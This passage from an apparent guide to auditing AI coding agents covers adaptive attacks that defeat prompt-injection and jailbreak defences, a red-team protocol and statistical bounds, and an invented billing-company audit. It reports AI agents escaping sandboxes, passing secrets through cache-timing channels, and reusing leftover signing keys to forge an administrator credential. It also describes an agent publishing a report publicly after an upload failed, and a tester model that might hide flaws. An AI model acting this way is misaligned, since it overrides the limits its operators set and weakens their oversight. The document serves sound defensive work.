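Permission checks, sandboxes and proofs all rely on unproven assumptions, such as that the sandbox has no unknown flaw. Engineers usually support these assumptions with tests, but most tests use inputs written in advance, which reveal little about an agent that makes up its own.

Suppose the billing company collects 1,000 wordings of a forbidden payment request, and its detector blocks 990 of them. The 99% score is an average over that list. An agent that keeps rewording its request may find a wording that passes, perhaps one not on the list, and can then use it every time.

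A fixed list of tests does more damage if developers also build the defence around it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorised attempt to break into a commercial coding assistant. The assistant's developers let it use only certain terminal commands, chosen from those that came up often in benchmark runs. Several of these commands had little-known features that could start other programs, and the testers used them to run their own code on the assistant's host. An assistant has no reason to use such features while working through a benchmark, so the benchmark runs did not reveal the risk.

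### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much adaptive attacks can change a defence's test results. They took twelve defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods that score each attempt and use the score to choose the next. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

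| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
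| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had already tried some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, so a test can be adaptive and still be far too weak.

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. All twelve depend on a language model or classifier reacting correctly to text, so the results don't apply to a mechanism that needs no such judgement, like keeping a payment key out of the agent's reach. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

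Some other defences have done much better against opponents that adapt. They include Anthropic's Sonnet 5 with extra safeguards and the last version of the monitor Tether, which stopped an agent on all ten test tasks. The developers of each defence ran the test themselves.

### A test protocol

Suppose the billing company wants to test the claim that its agent cannot send money without approval. It can proceed as follows:

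1. State the forbidden effect, and detect it from outside. "Money reaches an account that no approved invoice names" is an effect that the company can check on a test account's bank statement. If an AI model reads the transcripts and decides whether an attack succeeded, the tester may only have fooled the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to rule this out.
2. Give the tester the knowledge and feedback that the deployed agent will have. Knowing the design raised the success rate against MELON by 19 percentage points. Eykholt and colleagues had the coding assistant's source code, but thought a determined attacker could infer similar information by using the product. The assistant also posted detailed comments after failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on a private project first. A tester who received only refusals would have missed that weakness.
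3. Fix a search budget that matches the whole fleet. Fifty agents that each work 160 hours a month have 8,000 hours between them, so a test of 100 hours would cover little of the searching they could do.
4. Record the cost of each success, including the failed attempts before it. If the first route takes 40 hours to find and the next one takes 400 after repairs, the repairs have probably helped. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. An owner also needs to know how cheaply.
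5. Repair every path to the effect that the success points to. The coding assistant's developers had banned one dangerous option of a command but left a close equivalent available. OpenAI reports that AISI, the British government's testing institute, sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to changes in its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. A retrained classifier particularly needs a new attack afterwards, because training on known attacks gave three of Nasr's twelve defences hardly any protection against new ones.
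6. Repeat the search with fresh searchers. The company should keep the old successes as a check that repairs still work, but by now they are a fixed list. New testers may look in places that the first ones never considered.

The protocol fails if the tester is too weak, and a clean result doesn't rule that out. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr's automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The company can plant flaws of its own and count how many the tester finds. If a tester finds only 8 of 20 planted flaws, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that none exist. Even a tester that finds all 20 has been checked only on the kinds of flaw that the company's engineers could think of.

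A model used as a tester may also hold back. If it has learned to respect boundaries, it may stop at the first refusal unless the company clearly permits it to go on. It may also behave more carefully than it would at work if it recognises that it is being tested. The planted flaws help here too, unless the model can tell them from real ones.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the tester makes 300 independent runs and never gets a payment through. As with CircumEval's 80 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ falls to 5%:

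1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tester succeeds in less than about 1% of runs. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. (This shortcut needs *n* to be fairly large. For Tether's ten tasks, the exact bound is 26%.)

A rate of 1% still allows about 100 unauthorised payments in 10,000 runs. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs. A single success among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. After repairing the flaw, the company can't count the other 299 runs as clean, because they tested the old system.

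The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated ten times. If the result depends almost entirely on the task, as it did for GPT-5.4 in CircumEval's second codebase, repeating a task adds almost no information. The company has then effectively tested 30 tasks, and the bound is 9.5% of tasks.

A larger sample doesn't help if the deployed agent searches better than the tester. The 1% success rate against Spotlighting was a fair measurement of the fixed attacks. Millions more runs with the same attacks would have made it more precise without revealing that another attacker could succeed more than 95% of the time. The bound depends on the searcher's skill, knowledge and budget as much as on the mechanism.

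The bound also fails for an agent that remembers earlier runs. Suppose escaping takes two discoveries, the second possible only after the first, and each has a 2% chance per run. A tester that starts from nothing each time must make both in the same run, which happens about once in 2,500 runs, so 300 such runs have an 89% chance of producing no escape. An agent that can save its first discovery needs about 100 runs on average and has a 98% chance of escaping within 300.

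Agents can inherit discoveries even if they aren't given a memory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test run in which a model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. According to the same article, OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the summer's incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment. An agent can therefore carry over a habit of searching from training, even after every file has been wiped.

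To test for this, the company should let some testers keep notes between runs and treat each sequence of runs as a single trial. It will then have far fewer trials and a much weaker bound, but the bound will apply to the agent the company actually uses.

### How long a result lasts

Even a careful test covers only the searchers available when it is run. The research organisation METR tracks how quickly AI models improve by their *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would mean about tenfold growth in a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable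 answers.

Suppose human experts needed 100 hours to find a way out of the company's sandbox. On METR's trend, the horizon grows from 27 to 100 hours in just under two doublings, or about seven months. The sandbox could fail sooner, because a model succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon and sometimes succeeds on longer ones, and if a thousand agents are searching, only one has to succeed.

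The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the sandbox example, the seven months could then be anywhere from two and a half to eleven months. The doubling time is therefore a better guide to how often the company should repeat a test than to when a particular defence will fail.

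Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what models do on real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times those that OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times those at Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts about research in general, but it is less reassuring about workarounds, because an agent can usually detect at once whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where software can check the answer. Searching for a workaround seems closer to coding in that respect.

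A reasonable rule is to let a result expire after one doubling, or three to four months. It should expire sooner if the company changes the model, the settings or the agent's permissions, or if somebody publishes a relevant flaw.

### Models that test their own containment

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how briefly a test result can hold. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them itself. Continuous security testing was among the controls in place by 19 August, according to Maundrill (2026) in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 20 September, a research model still reached the internet through a badly configured filter on the system that looks up internet addresses.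 Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the summer's upgrades had proved insufficient.

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the containment on a much larger scale. Their goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate between isolated environments. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and sometimes had the source code. They found flaws in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access. In several experiments they escaped from lightweight virtual machines. Some also passed synthetic secrets between isolated machines through the timing of the processor's cache, although most of the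 hidden channels they found were slow and hard to exploit.

OpenAI repaired flaws, tightened network restrictions and worked with the maintainers of affected open-source software. In November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

Continual testing shortens how long a new flaw stays open. If the next test finds it, a flaw that appears at a random moment stays open for an average of six weeks with tests every three months, and 12 hours with daily tests. The long list of discoveries is good evidence that OpenAI's testers were capable and that the earlier containment was weak, but only the searches after the repairs can provide evidence of how many flaws remain.

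The tester may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing for. This is less of a problem when the deployed agent is the same model with the same tools and budget, because it will probably miss most of what the tester misses. But the next model, or an outside attacker who takes control of the agent, may find what the tester missed.

Shared blind spots also distort estimates of how many flaws remain. Suppose one tester finds six flaws and another finds five, three of which the first tester also found. The second tester found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of ten. Together the testers have found eight, leaving about two. If the testers are copies of one model, they may both find the same six flaws. The same calculation then gives a total of six, with none left, because it wrongly assumes the two searched independently.

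It would be worse if the tester shared an interest with the constrained agent, because a model that wanted to keep a way out for itself or its successors could find a flaw and not report it. Monitoring the tester's effects from outside would catch it using a flaw, but not noticing one and staying silent. OpenAI reported many flaws that its models found, which is evidence against models withholding flaws on a large scale, but a model could report many flaws and still omit one.

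The remedy for both problems is to use a mix of testers. In November, OpenAI announced a round of tests in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, will use OpenAI's own models. This brings in people with different experience, but the models will still share the same weaknesses. The billing company could add a model from another developer and at least one human expert. People, rather than models, should also choose which effects to test. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

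### What a clean result supports

If a full search finds nothing, the billing company can state what happened: "In December 2026, two AI models and one human expert, with full knowledge of the payment system, spent 8,000 hours trying to send money without approval. None succeeded." If the trials were independent, the company can add a bound on the failure rate for similar searchers. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

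A security claim about untried strategies needs an argument that covers all of them, such as a solver's check of every request or a proof about every input. In cryptography, it can be enough that a defence is hard to break, but Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computation on ordinary hardware offers no comparable protection.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes combining the two kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument about risk of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. For the billing company, the argument might be that only one program can use the payment key, and that this program accepts only invoices signed by the accountant. The testers should then concentrate on the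 argument's assumptions, for example by trying to obtain the signing key or get the program to accept an unsigned invoice.

For payments, the company can't replace that argument with more testing. By the earlier comparison of damage and cost, it could do without stronger controls only if fewer than 0.005 payments a month went wrong. At 10,000 runs a month, that is one failure in two million runs. Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence would take about six million runs without a failure, and the company would have to repeat them for the next model.

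## A complete audit of one coding agent

Owners usually have to check several claims at once, and a repair to one claim may depend on another. The deployment below is invented, and so are its figures, except those with a cited source.

The billing company runs a website where customers view and pay their invoices, and an AI agent maintains it. The agent reads customers' bug reports and the site's error log, writes *patches* (proposed changes to the code) and tests them in a sandbox, a virtual machine running on seL4. Once a patch has approval, a separate program installs it on the live site. The site's operators make six claims about the agent:

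1. It cannot read the customer database.
2. It cannot deploy without review.
3. Its code runs without network access.
4. The kernel beneath it is proved correct.
5. A detector catches 99% of leaked secrets.
6. Its patches are proved to meet their specification.

The auditor first chooses a model of the agent for each effect. For leaks of customer data, the auditor treats the agent as hostile, because a leak can't be undone and any customer can hide instructions in a bug report. For most other effects, the auditor treats it as adaptive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a typical case from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but a classifier stopped it.

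| Claim | Form of the guarantee | What the agent can change | Verdict | Repair | Restated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the database | Single-state check of permissions | The website's code, which can read the database | Fails | Filter the error log, and have two people review patches that handle customer data | The agent's account cannot read the database or gain permission to. Two people check any new code that could expose customer data, but they may miss something. |
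| Cannot deploy without review | Deterministic rule that covers every request | The patch and its description, but not the rule or the approvals | Holds | None | No version goes live unless a person has approved exactly that version. Approval does not show that it is harmless. |
| No network access | Enforced setting, tested from inside | Its requests to a package server that has an internet connection | Holds if neither the server nor the sandbox has an exploitable flaw | Install packages in advance and disconnect the server | Code that the agent runs before approval has no network connection, unless the sandbox has a flaw that testers missed. Approved code has the website's connections. |
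| Kernel proved correct | Proof about every behaviour in a model | Its system calls and its pattern of memory use | Holds if the hardware and the unverified code meet the proof's assumptions | Test the memory for Rowhammer, and keep secrets on another machine | In this configuration, the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, under the published assumptions. Timing is not covered. |
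| Detector catches 99% | Average over a fixed test set | The form in which a secret appears | Fails | Move live keys out of the agent's reach | The sandbox contains no live keys. The detector finds about 99% of test keys that somebody leaks by accident. |
| Patches proved | Proof of a statement that the agent wrote | The specification | Fails | Staff write the specification for the function that decides who sees which invoice | Every patch to that function comes with a proof that it meets the staff's specification. Other patches have no such proof. |

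The review claim holds because the operators built the rule well. The agent can't edit the rule or the program that installs patches, and it can't create accounts or act as a reviewer. Each approval applies to one exact version of a patch, so any later edit cancels it.

The network and kernel claims depend on conditions that the agent does not control. For example, the agent can exploit a flaw in the package server, but it cannot introduce one. The claim about patches depends on the specification matching what the operators meant. The agent writes the specification and can make that condition false, so the auditor records a failure.

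### Reading the database through the website

The operators' check correctly showed that the agent's account has no permission to read the database. But the agent writes the code for the website, which does have permission.

Suppose a customer reports that an invoice won't load. To find the cause, the agent adds a line of code that copies the customer's record into the error log whenever loading fails. The reviewer sees an ordinary debugging aid and approves it. The next day, the agent reads names and addresses in the log. The website has become a confused deputy, and no change to the agent's permissions would prevent this.

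The operators add a filter that the agent cannot change, because hiding the log completely would prevent the agent from diagnosing faults on the live site. The filter replaces each error report with one of 64 codes and delivers up to 1,000 codes once a day. This stops whole records from getting through by accident. A hostile agent could still write software that produces errors of its choice. Each code carries 6 bits, so the log could leak up to 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, a day, which is enough for about 15 names and addresses.

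A harmful patch could also show one customer's invoices to another without the agent reading anything. The operators' claim did not cover this, although customers would care about it just as much. Only the reviewers can stop such a patch, so the company needs to know how often they would notice one.

Anthropic tested something similar with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People approve commands in the middle of other work, so the company's reviewers should do better with a whole patch in front of them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests asking reviewers for a few large decisions instead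 of many small ones, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through the problem for a fictional robot maker whose AI agent writes product code. Their adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an exploit over many patches. It cannot write to the systems that check its work. The argument therefore can't rely on a reviewer outwitting the agent:

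- Every change must trace back to an approved request.
- Several automated tools check each change, and another analysis looks at all of the agent's changes together.
- Two people review safety-relevant changes, and on first reading they don't see the agent's explanation, which might sway them.
- If somebody confirms sabotage, the company suspends the agent and withdraws everything it has contributed since the last verified version.

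Barrett and colleagues had not yet gathered evidence that these controls work, and they note that the analysis across changes has no standard precedent.

The billing company adopts the two reviewers and the hidden explanation for patches that handle customer data. To test them, it adds 20 harmful patches to the queue, and the reviewers find 17. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could be as high as 34%. That is too high for a claim that customer data cannot leak, so the restated claim includes the possibility that the reviewers may miss something.

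### Live keys and test keys

The detector's vendor measured the 99% on secrets that people had pasted unchanged into code or logs, but a hostile agent can change a secret's form. The operators therefore move the database and payment system keys to another machine, where a separate program uses them. This leaves the agent with no live key to leak, though it can no longer run tests against the live payment system.

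The auditor keeps the fault model for the test keys that remain in the sandbox. These keys open only a test server with invented customers, so an outsider would gain almost nothing from one. The detector scans patches and logs overnight and reports only to the staff, so the agent never sees a refusal it could learn from.

About 20 test keys a month end up in a patch or log by accident, and the detector misses one every five months on average. The company could give every test run its own short-lived key, but that would cost about $2,000 a month. The test server shuts down once its monthly usage costs reach $1,000, so even if the detector missed every key, the stronger protection would cost more than the loss it prevented.

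### What the repairs cost

The agent proposes 40 patches a week, and ten of them handle customer data. Before the audit, one person spent 15 minutes on each patch, or ten hours a week. Now two people each spend 45 minutes on every patch that handles customer data, and one person still spends 15 minutes on each of the other 30, for a total of 22.5 hours a week.

| Repair | Lost function or delay | Extra staff time |
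|---|---|---|
| Filtered error log | The agent sees no details of live errors and may hear of them a day late | 4 hours a week, to diagnose faults by hand |
| Two reviewers for customer data | Ten patches a week wait about a day longer | 12.5 hours a week |
| Packages installed in advance | The agent waits half a day for each new package | 1 hour a week |
| Live keys on another machine | No tests against the live payment system | 40 hours once |
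| Specification written by staff | None | 60 hours once, then 2 hours a week |

The regular work takes 19.5 hours a week, which costs about $8,450 a month at $100 an hour. If a leak of the customer database would cost $1 million, the repairs are worth their running cost if they prevent more than one leak in about ten years. If the agent saves the staff 60 hours a week, the repairs use up about a third of that saving. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their case lacks such a comparison, which would include the cost of false alarms.

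The operators also consider adding an AI classifier to check each of the agent's 2,000 actions a day. Its main drawback would be blocking legitimate work, and published rates of such blocking by the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode differ greatly. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's results for 10,000 real actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich on 253 actions from tasks such as restarting a service.

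| Measurement | False-alarm rate | Legitimate actions blocked per day | Staff time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions, full classifier | 0.4% | 8 | 40 minutes |
| Real actions, first stage only | 8.5% | 170 | 14 hours |
| HKUST and ETH Zurich test | 19.8% | 396 | 33 hours |

The miss rates differ just as much. The classifier missed 81% of the harmful actions in the HKUST and ETH Zurich test, while Anthropic reports a 7% miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks and warns against applying that figure to real traffic. The company should measure both rates on its own agent's work before buying, but even then the guarantee should not rely on the classifier.

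A person approving all 2,000 actions would need five and a half hours a day at ten seconds each, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that they would soon stop reading. Waiting for approvals would also slow the agent down. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Business customers who adopted the mode also produce about 25% more patches, although teams that chose it may differ from the rest in other ways.

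### Recording the outcome as an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. Safety cases are one kind. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out such arguments as diagrams, with separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions. A table can hold the same parts. For customer data, the company's entry might be:

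| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's work does not expose customer data to anyone who isn't entitled to it. |
| Context | The model version, tools and permissions of 1 December 2026. Break-ins from outside have their own case. |
| Adversary | Writes code as well as the best reviewer and knows the review process, but cannot approve patches or change the filter. |
| Reasoning | The agent can reach customer data only through code on the live site, and people review all of that code first. |
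| Evidence | A reachability check of the permissions. Reviewers found 17 of 20 planted patches. |
| Assumptions | Reviewers read each patch without help from the agent. The list of programs that can read the database is complete. |
| Known objections | Reviewers may miss a harmful patch (open). Harm may be spread over several patches (open). Error codes can leak 750 bytes a day (accepted). |

Authors are most tempted to leave out the last row. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tells them to actively look for objections and record them, to guard against confirmation bias. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case does not support its main claim until its authors have refuted each objection, changed the system or the argument to meet it, or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The billing company's case is therefore incomplete. The operators must either accept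 the two open objections or keep the agent away from code that handles customer data.

SCSC also warns against objecting to the wrong part of an argument. The detector did catch 99% of the secrets in the vendor's test, so the evidence is sound. The mistake is inferring that it would catch as many when an agent chooses how to write them.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) observes that safety arguments usually concern a system's intended use, not adversarial use. The company's table therefore adds a row for the adversary. Barrett and colleagues also put mistakes and sabotage in separate branches, each with its own share of the permitted risk, which helps keep accident statistics out of the argument about sabotage.

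The agent should not supply the evidence about itself. It writes most of the website's tests, so a passed test counts as evidence only if somebody else has checked it. Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule to the agent's comments and descriptions, and to checking tools it helped build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI systems inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence used to assess their own safety.

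AI developers made more use of such documents in 2026. Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and the company aims to have outsiders review them. On the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, it expects to meet its own standard but says it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning without structured safety documentation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that OpenAI's guidelines also have somebody from another team write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. The billing company could easily adopt the dissenting report by asking an engineer who doesn't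 work on the website to write one.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so safety cases would rest on unprincipled judgements and could become a stamp of approval for companies that carry on as before. Westover is writing about the release of frontier models. The billing company's case is much narrower, and software can check parts of it, such as who may approve a patch. But the objection still applies to the decision that two reviewers are enough, so the case should name whoever made that decision and give the trial result next to it.

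### When to repeat the audit

The case describes one agent on one date. Barrett and colleagues tie their main claim about code review to the model version, the software around the model and its permissions. If any of these changes, their agent can propose patches but not merge them until it passes the checks again. The billing company's agent never merges its own patches, so the company stops it from working on customer data until the new checks are finished.

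| Event | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer releases a more capable version | The review trial, and the search for a way out of the sandbox |
| New tool | The agent gets a browser to test pages | The list of interfaces, and the network test from inside |
| New permission | The agent may edit the site's settings | The reachability check for the database and for deployment |
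| New disclosure | Researchers publish a flaw in a proof checker or processor | Every claim that relies on the affected part |

Some changes happen without any decision by the company. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on several plans, unless users had set a different default. If a company's case assumed that a person approved each action, that assumption could have become false overnight. The billing company should pin the model version and settings where it can, and regularly compare those in use with the ones in its case.

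Two of these events can also occur together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards in August to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

The company also needs a date for the next audit in case no such event occurs. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its framework at least every 12 months, and updates it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. A year may be reasonable for rules about who decides what, but it is too long for the review trial and the sandbox search, whose results are valid for only three to four months.

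A serious disclosure may require action before anyone can repeat the audit. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to immediately pause all affected training if a new vulnerability could invalidate the safety case. The billing company can prepare by listing the components each claim depends on. If someone publishes a flaw in seL4 at night, the person on call can use the list to see that the agent's sandbox has to stop but the website can keep running.
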